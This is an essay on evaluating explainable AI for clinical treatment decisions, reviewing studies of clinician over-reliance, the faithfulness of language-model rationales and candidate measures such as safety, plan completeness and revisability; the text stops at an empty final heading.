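# Evaluating explainable AI for clinical decisions by the safety, completeness and revisability of the resulting action

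## Explanations, recommendations and treatment decisions

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a set of methods that give people reasons for an AI system's output. In medicine, that output may be a diagnosis, a risk score or a recommendation. Some methods draw the reasons from the model's workings, while others produce them as text alongside the answer. Therapeutic XAI is the branch that deals with explanations accompanying advice on what to do for a patient, where "advice" means the recommendation without its explanation. For example, a system might advise halving a drug dose and explain that the patient's kidney function weighed heavily in the result.

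Developers usually add explanations so that clinicians can judge how far to trust a system. It is harder to tell whether explanations improve treatment, because their effect on patients depends on the clinician, who may ignore them, misread them or act on them for poor reasons.

The word "explanation" is hard to define. Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, presented definitions to clinicians, developers and theorists in a Delphi study, which seeks agreement over repeated rounds of questionnaires. Many participants objected that the answer depends on who needs the explanation and why. The resulting definition describes a tool that gives a user insight into how a model functions and why it produced a particular output. This definition suits a risk score better than it suits a paragraph of clinical argument from a language model, which clinicians are also given as an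 explanation.

### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, imagine a system that recommends a change in a drug dose and shows +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. Such numbers often come from SHAP, a method that borrows from game theory a way of dividing a total among players. The contributions add up exactly:

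output for this patient = average output + sum of the contributions

If those three were the model's only inputs, this patient's output would be 0.19 above the average. A physician can see from this that kidney function moved the output more than age did, but not why it should change the dose.

With images, the same idea produces a heat map, which marks the regions that most influenced the model's output. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from a British research hub on healthcare AI, gives the example of two brain scans that a model correctly classified as cancerous. The marked region matches the tumour fairly well in one scan but covers the eyeball in the other.

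A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, built one for a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Their example patient scored in the top 5% of risk, but would have scored below that threshold with a lower heart rate, a lower breathing rate, less supplementary oxygen and a higher blood pressure. A related method, the rule-based explanation, lists conditions that are enough to keep the output unchanged. For the same patient, these were a lactate above 1.4 at one time point and high readings for oxygen, breathing and heart rate about five hours later. While those conditions held, changes elsewhere in the record were unlikely to bring the patient below the threshold.

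Other systems retrieve similar cases. A physician treating pneumonia might see five earlier patients with comparable scans and blood results, the drugs each received and how each fared. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians from intensive care and emergency medicine for *What Clinicians Want*. Some wanted to see similar patients for this purpose, though the format did not appeal to them when time was short. Similarity is also hard to define, because patients with the same outcome may have reached it in very different ways.

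Finally, a language model can write a rationale in prose. For a patient with fever and flank pain, it might write that the infection has probably reached the kidney and that the antibiotic must therefore reach kidney tissue. Some systems combine forms of explanation. *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* describes a system in which a conventional model predicts the risk of a return visit, SHAP supplies the attributions, and a language model turns them into text using statistics on the wider patient group.

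### Reports on the model and arguments for the answer

Attributions, heat maps, counterfactuals and rules are all meant to describe something about the model, though they may do so badly. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* that methods applied after training tend to put ease of understanding ahead of completeness, which can hide strong interactions between inputs. Someone with access to the model can still test whether the description is accurate. Similar cases can serve as such a description only if the system chose them using the same similarity measure that produced its output. Otherwise they are precedents, which a clinician may or may not find persuasive.

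A language model's rationale reads like a report of its reasoning, but the model can produce a convincing rationale whether or not the considerations in it influenced the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with the distinction between faithful explanations and merely plausible ones. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the output.

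Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested whether the answers of three commercial models from 2025 depended on the reasoning the models gave for them. Each model answered 100 medical examination questions and wrote out its reasoning steps. The researchers then blanked out the part of the question behind each step, one step at a time, and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. The other steps may still have contributed, since an examination question often contains several clues to the same answer and a model could use all of them without needing any particular one. But the result is a good reason to treat a written rationale only as an argument for the answer until a test shows that it also describes how the model reached it.

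Some designers want an explanation to argue for a recommendation rather than report how the model reached it. Meske and colleagues separate the question "How did the algorithm decide?" from "Why does this make sense?", and propose systems that answer the second for practitioners. This is useful because a physician can check an argument against the patient's record and the guidelines, wherever the argument came from. But the physician cannot discover from an argument alone that the model was looking at the eyeball. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also notes that even when a model is complete and correct, its stated reasoning may not have caused its answer.

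### How treating differs from diagnosing

Much of the research on medical XAI concerns diagnosis, where the system outputs a label that is usually right or wrong. Treatment, by contrast, is part of what medical educators call "management reasoning", which *Management reasoning scripts* (Cook, Stephenson and colleagues, 2022) defines to include treatment, further tests, follow-up visits and the allocation of limited resources. A single decision therefore contains several actions. A physician who prescribes the right drug but forgets the blood test that would reveal its side effects has still made a poor plan.

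There is also usually more than one acceptable plan. Cook, Durning and colleagues (2019), in *Management Reasoning*, observe that a patient's preferences and a clinic's practical constraints should not influence a diagnosis, but that management nearly always involves weighing them. Two patients with the same disease can therefore rightly receive different prescriptions. Some treatments are still plainly harmful for a given patient, and a measure of quality can count those without treating any one plan as the correct one.

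Clinicians also have to monitor and adjust treatment, because it can take hours or months to work, fail or cause harm. Diagnoses change as well, but *Management Reasoning*, an article from CLOSLER, a clinical-excellence initiative at Johns Hopkins, sensibly points out that a later change in the illness does not make the original diagnosis incorrect, whereas a management decision is rarely final when it is made. Management decisions are also often urgent, and a physician may have to start treatment while the diagnosis is still provisional.

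A well-argued plan may not be a good one, even when no machine is involved. The investigators in the 2022 study reviewed ten videos of staged consultations. In one of the least effective consultations, the physician fluently explained the reasons for treatment, recommended a drug, listed its side effects, arranged follow-up and ended the visit without letting the patient speak.

### Why a good predictor can be a bad reason to treat

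Most of the explanation methods above were developed for predictive models. Such a model can predict well from patterns in past data, whether or not those patterns are causal. Carriero and colleagues illustrated this by simulating data on kidney disease from a causal structure they had chosen. Smoking raised blood pressure, which led to kidney disease, and diabetes led to both kidney disease and insulin prescriptions. Age also raised the risk of kidney disease. They then trained a model on data from 20,000 simulated hospital patients but left out whether each patient had diabetes.

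The model performed respectably and would rank a patient with kidney disease above one without it about 80% of the time. SHAP showed an insulin prescription as the strongest predictor, although insulin had no effect on the disease, because the prescription stood in for the missing diabetes diagnosis. Smoking, a true cause, came last because blood pressure already carried its information. Greater age appeared to lower the risk because the study included only people in hospital. A physician who acted on the top predictor would stop the insulin, which would not help the kidneys and would probably make the patient worse.

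The researchers designed their simulation to demonstrate this problem, and a simulation cannot measure how often it occurs in practice. It does show that more faithful explanations would not fix the problem, because SHAP accurately described the patterns in the model, but those patterns were not a guide to treatment. Some models do estimate the effect of a treatment, but Carriero and colleagues note that the assumptions behind a causal interpretation typically hold for at most one variable, usually the treatment, and not for the others on the list.

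Counterfactual explanations make the same mistake more likely because they look like instructions. In the example from Brown and colleagues, a lower heart rate would help lower the predicted risk, but a drug that slows the heart would not necessarily help the patient. The counterfactual changes an input to the model, and the drug would leave whatever was driving the heart rate in place.

Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, argue that feature attribution may suffice for communicating a risk, but that an intervention needs a counterfactual or mechanistic justification. One has to add that the counterfactual must be about the patient, not the model's input. They also report the opposing view of the philosopher Alex J. London, who holds that medicine often relies on empirically validated associations without knowing the mechanism, so accuracy should come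 before explanation. London has a point about mechanisms, but the association that justifies a treatment is between giving it and what happens next, ideally shown in a randomised trial, not between a blood result and a bad outcome.

In an invented case that later sections return to, an older patient with failing kidneys has a urinary tract infection that has led to sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An AI system recommends a full dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. Its explanation cites low blood pressure and raised lactate, a blood marker that often rises when the circulation is failing. Both readings may predict sepsis very well and are reasons to treat quickly, but they do not support choosing gentamicin over another antibiotic, or a full dose over a smaller one. The explanation omits the state of the patient's kidneys, which bears most directly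 on that choice.

### From explanation to outcome

One physician might notice the gap and take it as a warning. Another might see two alarming numbers and order the dose. Whatever good or harm an explanation does to a patient has to pass through a chain of this kind:

advice and explanation → clinician's judgement → action → patient's outcome

Clinicians interviewed by Tonekaboni and colleagues said that, before acting on a prediction, they first try to understand it and then rationalise it by reconciling it with what they know of the patient. An explanation can change this judgement without changing the action. Brown and colleagues measured whether explanations changed how 39 nurses and physicians ranked the signs of danger in five synthetic cases. The participants did not have to treat anyone, so the study is evidence about judgement rather than action. Even when a clinician orders a dangerous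 dose, a pharmacist may catch it before it reaches the patient, or the patient may recover in spite of it. CLOSLER's article also notes that a bad outcome does not always mean a bad decision. There is therefore a case for measuring the action itself, which is closer to the explanation than the outcome is and affects the patient more directly than an opinion does.

The explanation effect is the difference in an outcome between clinicians shown advice with an explanation and clinicians shown the same advice without one:

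explanation effect = average outcome with advice and explanation − average outcome with advice alone

"Outcome" here can be anything a study measures, from the accuracy of a decision to a patient's survival. The comparison with advice alone is essential. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose diagnostic accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction plus a heat map. Accuracy rose by 5.2 percentage points with the prediction and by another 0.8 with the heat map, which the review counts as no added accuracy. Comparing only the first and last figures would have attributed the full 6-point gain to "explainable AI", although most of it came with the prediction alone.

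An average can also hide opposing effects. If an explanation makes clinicians follow advice more often, whether or not it is right, it reduces under-reliance, which means rejecting advice they should have followed. It also increases over-reliance, because clinicians accept more advice that they should have rejected, as the full dose of gentamicin may well be. The net effect depends on how often the system errs and how badly.

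### Candidate measures of the resulting action

Safety, completeness and revisability are candidates for judging what clinicians do after seeing an explanation. They do not form an established instrument.

The safety of the resulting actions is measured by the harm that errors in them cause or could cause, with errors weighted by how severe that harm could be. These include errors of commission, such as giving a drug that injures the patient, and errors of omission, such as leaving out a drug the patient needed. Plan completeness is the share of needed actions that the final plan contains, usually weighted by severity. The two measures overlap, since a missing antibiotic makes a plan both less safe and less complete, so adding the two scores would count that error twice.

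Revisability is how readily and appropriately the plan and the system change when they are wrong, and each needs its own score. Plan revisability measures whether the clinician changes the plan when new evidence counts against it and keeps it otherwise. If the invented patient's kidney function worsens overnight and the physician stops the gentamicin, the physician has revised the plan, even if the system still recommends the drug. System correctability measures how readily the software changes its advice after a valid correction and whether it keeps its advice after an invalid one. The advice should change if a physician enters the missing kidney results, but the system should not return to recommending the full dose because a physician wrongly insists that the kidneys are fine.

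## Why satisfaction, trust and accuracy are not enough

Most studies of AI advice in medicine do not measure the safety, completeness or revisability of what clinicians do with it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 experiments and deployments, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirty-six concerned diagnosis and only three prescribing. Only two took place in a working clinical environment.

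Of the 45 studies, 33 measured performance, 20 measured attitudes such as trust, and 18 measured what the review classes as actions. Only five measured all three. Performance usually meant accuracy, the share of decisions that were correct, which 26 of the 33 studies used. The "actions" were further from treatment than the word suggests, since most of these studies recorded how often clinicians agreed with the AI or changed their minds after seeing its advice. Two used a measure called weight on advice, which suits quantities such as a dose:

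weight on advice = (final decision − initial decision) ÷ (advice − initial decision)

If a physician plans to give 200 mg of a drug, receives advice to give 400 mg and orders 300 mg, the weight on advice is 0.5, whether 400 mg was the right dose or a dangerous one. Two studies did measure over-reliance, by recording agreement with wrong advice specifically.

Thirteen of the studies compared clinicians' performance with explained and unexplained AI. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Jackson and colleagues point out that performance figures alone do not show why an AI system helped or failed to help, because they do not measure whether clinicians trusted or followed the advice.

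The pattern is similar in medical imaging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Explanations improved understanding in 25 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and trust in 24 of 33. Only 11 of the 51 studies considered safety, which the review takes to mean whether explanations reduce the risk that clinicians uncritically accept wrong predictions. Of the six that tested it explicitly, two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

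Six studies are too few to conclude that explanations are unsafe. The two that found a benefit were also small, with 10 and 16 clinicians, and tested systems designed to make clinicians think harder. One system presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar cases instead of a heat map. These results suggest that safety depends on the kind of explanation, but they provide little evidence about heat maps, the most common kind. None of the 51 studies measured the effects on patients' outcomes.

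Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and observed that most work in the field measures understanding, trust and performance. About half of the purely quantitative studies in their review had 16 or fewer participants.

### The CLIX-M checklist

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) proposed a 14-item checklist to standardise these evaluations, *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*. Researchers using it state what an explanation is for, then assess its clinical and technical qualities and its use in examining the model.

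Clinicians rate three of the items on four-point scales. Domain relevance runs from "very irrelevant" to "very relevant", coherence from "very incoherent" to "very coherent", and actionability from "not actionable" to "highly actionable". Coherence means agreement with medical knowledge and with clinicians' own reasoning. Brankovic and colleagues advise using several raters and warn against adding the three ratings together, since each measures a different quality.

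The technical items include correctness, the fraction of explanations that match the right answer where one is known. Others cover how much explanations change when developers retrain the model or switch explanation methods, and whether the method can capture causes. The remaining items cover bias, patterns in the model's errors, and limitations.

These ratings can reveal a lot about an explanation before anyone uses it on a ward. If five intensive-care physicians find the top-ranked factors irrelevant, developers should know. The checklist gives the example of length of stay, which may predict deterioration well but isn't something the clinician can change. The causal item is also useful because it requires researchers to say when an explanation shows only correlations.

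However, no item on the checklist records what a clinician decides after reading the explanation. A high coherence rating is also not clearly a good sign. Clinicians would rate the heat map from CHAI's article, which marked the eyeball instead of the tumour, as very incoherent, yet it gives exactly the warning a physician needs. An explanation that fits medical knowledge perfectly but supports wrong advice would score well and do more damage. Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional and acknowledge that an explanation can seem actionable without being causally valid. The checklist works best for screening explanations before researchers test their effect on decisions.

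### Satisfaction and trust

Satisfaction is how much clinicians like an explanation or find it clear and useful. It matters for adoption because busy clinicians ignore tools that annoy them. But liking an explanation does not prevent a clinician from following bad advice. In one study from the imaging review, ten clinicians preferred SHAP to the alternatives in 58% of cases, and they followed the AI's prediction 86% of the time even when the researchers had deliberately chosen cases that it got wrong. The explanations did not prevent this compliance, but they may not have caused it either, since the review reports no comparison with unexplained predictions.

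Clinicians' own reports of understanding are hardly more reliable. In another study from the same review, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six kinds of AI output. A physician who misreads an explanation but finds it clear will still rate it highly.

Trust is closer to action than satisfaction is, since people who trust a system tend to follow it, but following it helps only if the system is right. Jackson and colleagues list four studies in which explanations could raise trust or related attitudes, and two in which explanations made clinicians' performance worse. In one study, which appears in both lists, clinicians came to trust the system more but performed worse with it. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports a milder mismatch in an experiment with 116 clinicians. Explanations increased their trust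 in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses but did not improve their accuracy.

Lower trust can be the better result. In two studies from Jackson and colleagues' review, explanations reduced trust when the AI's advice was wrong. The review therefore recommends aiming for "appropriate trust", which is high when the AI is trustworthy and low when it is not. This is a better goal, but a trust questionnaire alone cannot measure it. Researchers must also know which pieces of advice were wrong and how clinicians responded to each. With that information they can measure over-reliance and under-reliance directly, and the questionnaire mainly helps to explain them.

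### Faithfulness

Researchers can test an explanation's faithfulness without relying on anyone's opinion. A faithful explanation can help a developer find faults in a model, but its effect on a treatment decision is less certain.

In the earlier invented case of the patient with sepsis and failing kidneys, suppose the system's original explanation comes from a language model with no access to the system's workings. It recites textbook points, including that the gentamicin dose depends on kidney function. The developers then replace it with an accurate report of what drove the recommendation, namely low blood pressure and raised lactate. The new explanation is more faithful, but a physician who would have looked up the kidney results because the old text mentioned kidney function may now see two urgent readings and order the full dose.

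A careful physician might notice that the kidneys are missing from the new list, and the old text might have given the false impression that the system had already taken them into account. Both are good reasons to prefer the faithful version, and for some physicians it would lead to a safer dose. The example shows only that a more faithful explanation does not always lead to better action. To find out how often it fails to, researchers would have to show both versions to physicians and compare what they order.

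### Actionability

An evaluation concerned with action might naturally ask whether an explanation is actionable, a word researchers use in several ways. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) define actionability in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* as the ability to support practical action. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imagined decisions made with an AI system. In the doctors' scenario, they had to set drug doses for a hospital patient whom other doctors were also treating. The researchers used the interviews to compile a catalogue of 12 kinds of information and 60 actions that people might take with that information.

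The catalogue helps designers by making them state what they expect each piece of information to lead to. For instance, a developer who displays the variables behind a dose might expect doctors to phone the pharmacist, and could then test whether they do. However, the catalogue counts changes of belief as actions, alongside phone calls and requests for patient records. One doctor, asked what they would do after seeing the model's variables, talked about trusting the application more. An explanation could therefore count as actionable because it increased trust, which is the same problem the previous measure had.

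*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) defines actions more strictly, as decisions that people would not have made without the insight into the model. It also grades studies by how precisely they specify an action and how well they test whether the action helps. This distinction matters in medicine, where a precise but untested suggestion, such as the lower heart rate in Brown and colleagues' counterfactual, can be dangerous.

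The imaging review shows how much ratings can differ from behaviour. Actionability had the best results of any quality it examined, with positive findings in 20 of 22 studies, but those studies mostly asked clinicians whether explanations seemed useful or would fit into their work. Only two of the six safety studies were positive.

More actionable output can also spread errors more effectively. In one experiment in Jackson and colleagues' review, participants agreed more with AI that gave instructions than with AI that conveyed information neutrally. The experiment concerned the form of the advice and not an explanation of it, but an explanation that makes advice easier to act on will likewise help when the advice is right and do harm when it is wrong.

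### Accuracy

Accuracy has an advantage over satisfaction and trust because a correct diagnosis is usually better for the patient than an incorrect one. But as a measure of treatment, it gives every error the same weight, and it usually scores one answer when the patient needs a whole plan.

The size of the first weakness is easy to calculate from an experiment by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. The researchers asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Each participant judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI system that was right about ten and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the prediction with the model's confidence, or to see it with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation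 from the language model GPT-4V.

The written explanations produced the largest gain in overall accuracy. They also produced the largest loss when the AI was wrong.

| Change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction alone | Prediction with written explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | +8.6 | +13.4 | +4.8 |
| AI was wrong | −14.6 | −21.1 | −6.5 |
| All photographs | +4.8 | +7.7 | +2.9 |

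The overall result is positive because the AI was usually right. For example, of 1,200 judgements, 1,000 follow a correct prediction and 200 follow a wrong one. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding the explanation prevents 48 errors when the prediction is correct but causes 13 more when it is wrong. Overall accuracy reflects only the net reduction of 35 errors.

Weighting the errors by severity can reverse this result. The explanation does more harm than good if

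13 × average severity of an added error > 48 × average severity of a prevented error

For the explanation to be harmful on balance, the 13 added errors would have to be about 3.7 times as severe as the 48 prevented ones. This is plausible, because a missed melanoma can be fatal, whereas mistaking a mole for melanoma usually leads to a worrying appointment and perhaps a biopsy. The answer depends on how many of the 13 were missed cancers and how many of the 48 were false alarms, which the overall accuracy figure does not show.

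Across all four displays, AI assistance raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points overall and by about 11 points for ordinary moles. Since half of the photographs showed melanoma, accuracy for melanoma must have risen by only about one point. The AI mainly helped people recognise harmless moles. That is useful, but most people told that an AI improves melanoma detection by 6 points would expect a larger gain in spotting melanomas.

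Accuracy measures only whether the physician made the right choice, which is a bigger weakness when assessing treatment than when assessing the diagnosis of a mole from a photograph. If a sepsis case is scored by whether the physician chooses an acceptable antibiotic, one who does so but orders no follow-up of the kidneys gets full marks, while one who picks a slightly inferior drug and arranges all the necessary monitoring gets none. If an explanation made physicians surer of the best antibiotic but led some of them to stop checking for side effects, accuracy would rise while the patients' care got worse.

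Accuracy can also miss a benefit. An explanation might not change a physician's first answer but still make the physician unsure enough to request another test before treating. A score based on the first answer would show no improvement, although the patient might be much better off.

### Physicians and skin lesions

Xu and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of entering up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin photographs. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. The AI was right in roughly 79% of cases.

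*Nature Medicine* published a version of the research in August 2026. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with the written explanation. The earlier preprint by Xu and colleagues gives the first figure in percentage points, so the explanation group gained about 8 points less, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 153 physicians spread over four displays, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The results don't support the idea that the explanations made physicians more accurate, and they are only weak evidence that the explanations made them less accurate.

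DHInsights reports that physicians who received written explanations became more confident when they were right and more cautious when they were wrong. But Xu and colleagues found that, for lay people, written explanations weakened the link between confidence and correctness when the AI erred. A Columbia University article, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, suggests that physicians use an explanation to check their own thinking, whereas lay people are more likely to adopt its reasoning as their own.

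This is plausible, and well-placed doubt could help a patient more than a few extra points of accuracy, because a physician who is unsure about a rash can refer the patient to a dermatologist. But the experiment ended with a diagnosis and a confidence rating, so it did not test whether better-matched confidence would have led to better referrals.

Both groups, including the physicians, did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement. Xu told Columbia University that physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw written explanations first. Jackson and colleagues describe one study in which overall performance was better when people saw the AI's suggestion first. The two findings are compatible, because deferring early to a system that is usually right may raise average performance while making its errors harder to resist.

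### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more encouraging conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a trial led from LMU Munich. They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, who each typed a diagnosis for 20 real cases. Each case included a short description and at least one CT or MRI image.

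The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into four groups. One worked without AI. Another received a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, and a third received a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each. The fourth received a step-by-step argument leading to a diagnosis. This last group was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2).

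That figure combines the effect of the advice with the effect of its explanation. The group that received the diagnosis alone was 5.0 points above the group without AI, although that difference was not statistically significant. The effect of the explanation is closer to the remaining 7.2 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2, which is compatible with anything from almost no benefit to a large one.

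Even the 7.2 points may not all come from the explanation, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It diagnosed 80% of the 20 cases correctly with the step-by-step prompt and 75% with the plain one, a difference of one case. If every radiologist in the first group had got that case right and everyone in the second had got it wrong, it would account for 5 of the 7.2 points. The real contribution was probably smaller but could still be a substantial part of the difference.

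Spitzer and colleagues tried in two ways to separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of differences in GPT-4's advice. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct, the step-by-step group still did better. When they included only cases in which GPT-4 was right under every format or wrong under every format, the step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. They reply that this restriction removes the cases where AI support made the biggest difference. That is fair, but the groups received different advice in those cases, so including them cannot isolate the effect of the explanation.

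Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their figures on wrong diagnoses offer only limited support for this, because radiologists who saw a step-by-step argument were no better at rejecting errors. They followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses, while those who saw the diagnosis without this argument followed 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the short accompanying text was correct.

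The lists of possible diagnoses were clearly worse in this respect, with radiologists following the leading suggestion in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases where it was wrong. In a summary of the trial, LMU suggests that a list may seem to cover every possibility. This warning is useful because listing alternatives is standard medical practice and looks like a safeguard.

### Why the results differ

The two experiments disagree less than they appear to. In both, physicians who received AI advice with an explanation did better than physicians working without AI. The experiments differ on whether the explanation added anything to the advice. Its estimated effect was about −8 points for the primary care physicians, which is compatible with no effect, and +7 points for the radiologists, which is only just distinguishable from no effect.

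The most important difference between the studies may be the advice. Xu and colleagues took their predictions from a separate image model, and the explanations were written around those predictions afterwards. Spitzer and colleagues changed the prompt, which changed some of the diagnoses. Part of the radiologists' apparent gain from explanations could therefore have come from better advice.

The explanations were also generated differently. In the skin study, GPT-4V justified a label that another model had already chosen. When that model misclassified an irregular mole as melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's asymmetry as a sign of cancer. Such an explanation is unlikely to expose the error. In the radiology trial, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before giving its own diagnosis, so a radiologist had a better chance of finding the step where it went wrong. However, the radiologists did not reject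 more of the wrong diagnoses, so this is not a good reason to prefer the step-by-step format.

The participants also differed. Radiologists were reading the kind of images they read every day, while the primary care physicians were working near the limits of their competence. Specialists may be better able to check a detailed argument. The plain version in the skin study included the model's confidence, which may already have given physicians much of the information they needed.

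Chance could explain a good deal of the rest, since each group had only about 25 radiologists or 38 primary care physicians. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) also reports contrary evidence within dermatology, where 76 participants diagnosed more accurately with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone. The present evidence does not support the conclusion that explanations help radiologists and hinder primary care physicians. Participants in these experiments did not choose treatments, and the next section covers the few experiments that used unsafe treatment advice.

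### Whether a validated system needs an explanation

If explanations have such uncertain effects, perhaps medicine can do without them. Alex J. London's argument for putting accuracy before explanation supports this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they were right to do so because they had good evidence that it worked. By the same reasoning, doctors should be able to use a thoroughly tested AI system without understanding how it works. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam similarly argued in 2021 that current explanation methods offer false hope for individual decisions and that rigorous validation is a more direct route to safety.

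Sune Holm calls this position the "validation view" and contrasts it with the "explanation view", which holds that clinicians need access to the reasons for an output before they can justifiably use it. He defends the explanation view in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2023). He argues that validation alone does not meet the standards of evidence-based medicine, and that an AI output alone cannot determine what to do. A clinician still has to connect the output to the patient's circumstances.

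The aspirin comparison is also incomplete, because validation of an AI system often tests only whether its outputs match known answers, not what happens to patients treated on its advice. Even a trial showing that a system helps on average would not identify the patients for whom its advice is wrong. An explanation might help by revealing that the system did not account for a patient's kidney function. Orgad and colleagues add that standard evaluations can detect a model's failures but not their source, which matters to whoever has to repair the model.

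These replies show what explanations could do, but London's side can fairly answer that explanations often fail to do it. Lay participants in Xu and colleagues' study became easier to mislead when they received reasons. Brankovic and colleagues take an intermediate position that seems sensible for treatment. They hold that explanations add to clinical judgement, but that non-causal explanations without strong empirical support cannot guide which intervention to choose.

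Part of this dispute can be tested. If the validation view is right, clinicians using a well-tested system should treat patients about as well without explanations as with them. If explanations help in the way their defenders hope, the benefit should appear mainly where the advice is wrong for a particular patient. Averaging over right and wrong advice could miss that benefit, or could hide a harm, as the overall accuracy figure did for lay people. A study therefore needs to give the same advice to clinicians with and without explanations, record the treatment that follows, and report the results for right and wrong advice separately.

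Validation must also cover the explanation. In the skin-lesion experiment, the same image model supplied all the predictions, but people made different decisions depending on the text shown with them. A hospital that adds a persuasive explanation to a model's advice therefore needs evidence about the two together, even if the model has been shown to be accurate and clinicians do well with its advice alone.

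Some arguments for explanation would hold even if a trial found that explanations had no effect on treatment decisions. For example, a physician is responsible for a prescription and may owe the patient a reason for it. But a developer who claims that explanations make treatment safer should have to show that clinicians act more safely when given them.

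## Whether explanations make the resulting actions safer

In the invented sepsis case, the AI system recommends a full dose of gentamicin for a patient whose kidneys are failing. If the physician orders a safer antibiotic, the patient gets safe treatment despite the unsafe advice. The reverse also happens when a system recommends a suitable drug and a physician who distrusts the advice orders gentamicin instead. Safety therefore depends on the action the physician takes, and researchers cannot establish it by grading the advice or the explanation.

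An action is unsafe if it exposes the patient to a harm that a reasonable alternative would have avoided, given what the clinician could have known at the time. This definition covers potential harm, so an order for too much gentamicin is unsafe even if a pharmacist intercepts it. Actual harm matters more to patients, but counting only actual harm can hide a danger. If an explanation led physicians to write dangerous orders more often and the pharmacy caught every one, a count of injured patients would show no problem until a short-staffed pharmacy missed one. Experiments with written cases or mannequins can measure only potential harm, while a study on a ward can measure both and should report them separately.

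The frequency of errors also needs to be separated from their severity. Few people would say that ten orders that each cause a day of nausea are worse than one that destroys a patient's kidneys. A severity weight makes an error count for more when its possible harm is worse. If nausea has a weight of 1 and kidney failure a weight of 50, the ten minor errors total 10 and the single severe error counts as 50. These weights are value judgements, and two sensible panels could choose different ones.

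The rate of severe harm avoids most of that difficulty. It is the share of all decisions that cause, or could cause, harm above a stated threshold, such as permanent injury or death. But it excludes less severe harm, and because severe harms are rare, a study needs many decisions to compare their rates. Leaving out a needed treatment can be as unsafe as giving a harmful one, but this section mostly concerns advice that a clinician follows or rejects.

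### Unsafe advice followed and sound advice rejected

Two rates connect the advice to the action:

share of unsafe advice followed = unsafe recommendations followed ÷ unsafe recommendations shown

share of sound advice rejected = sound recommendations rejected ÷ sound recommendations shown

The share of unsafe advice that physicians follow measures over-reliance, and the share of sound advice they reject measures under-reliance. Neither measure is enough alone, because a physician could score perfectly on the first by ignoring the system or on the second by always following it. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) warns that both kinds of misplaced reliance can compromise clinical performance.

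Whether a physician "followed" the advice is less clear with doses. A physician who moves only halfway towards a dangerous recommended dose, as in the earlier example of weight on advice, has not followed the advice exactly but may still order too much. Comparing the final dose with a range that experts have judged acceptable is safer than checking whether it matches the advice.

Another complication is that the clinician may have intended the same action all along. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, dealt with this by recording decisions before and after the advice. They gave each of 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions, some about treatment. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer and the guideline and textbook passages it cited in support. They rated whether each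 passage supported the model's answer, then kept or changed their own.

Chanda and colleagues counted only the cases where the advice could have improved or worsened a physician's answer. When the physician was wrong and the system was right, physicians adopted the advice 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. These figures isolate changes of mind better than the simple rates, but they leave out cases where the physician independently made the same mistake as the system. A safety evaluation should count those errors too, because the patient receives the wrong treatment either way.

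### Calculating expected harm

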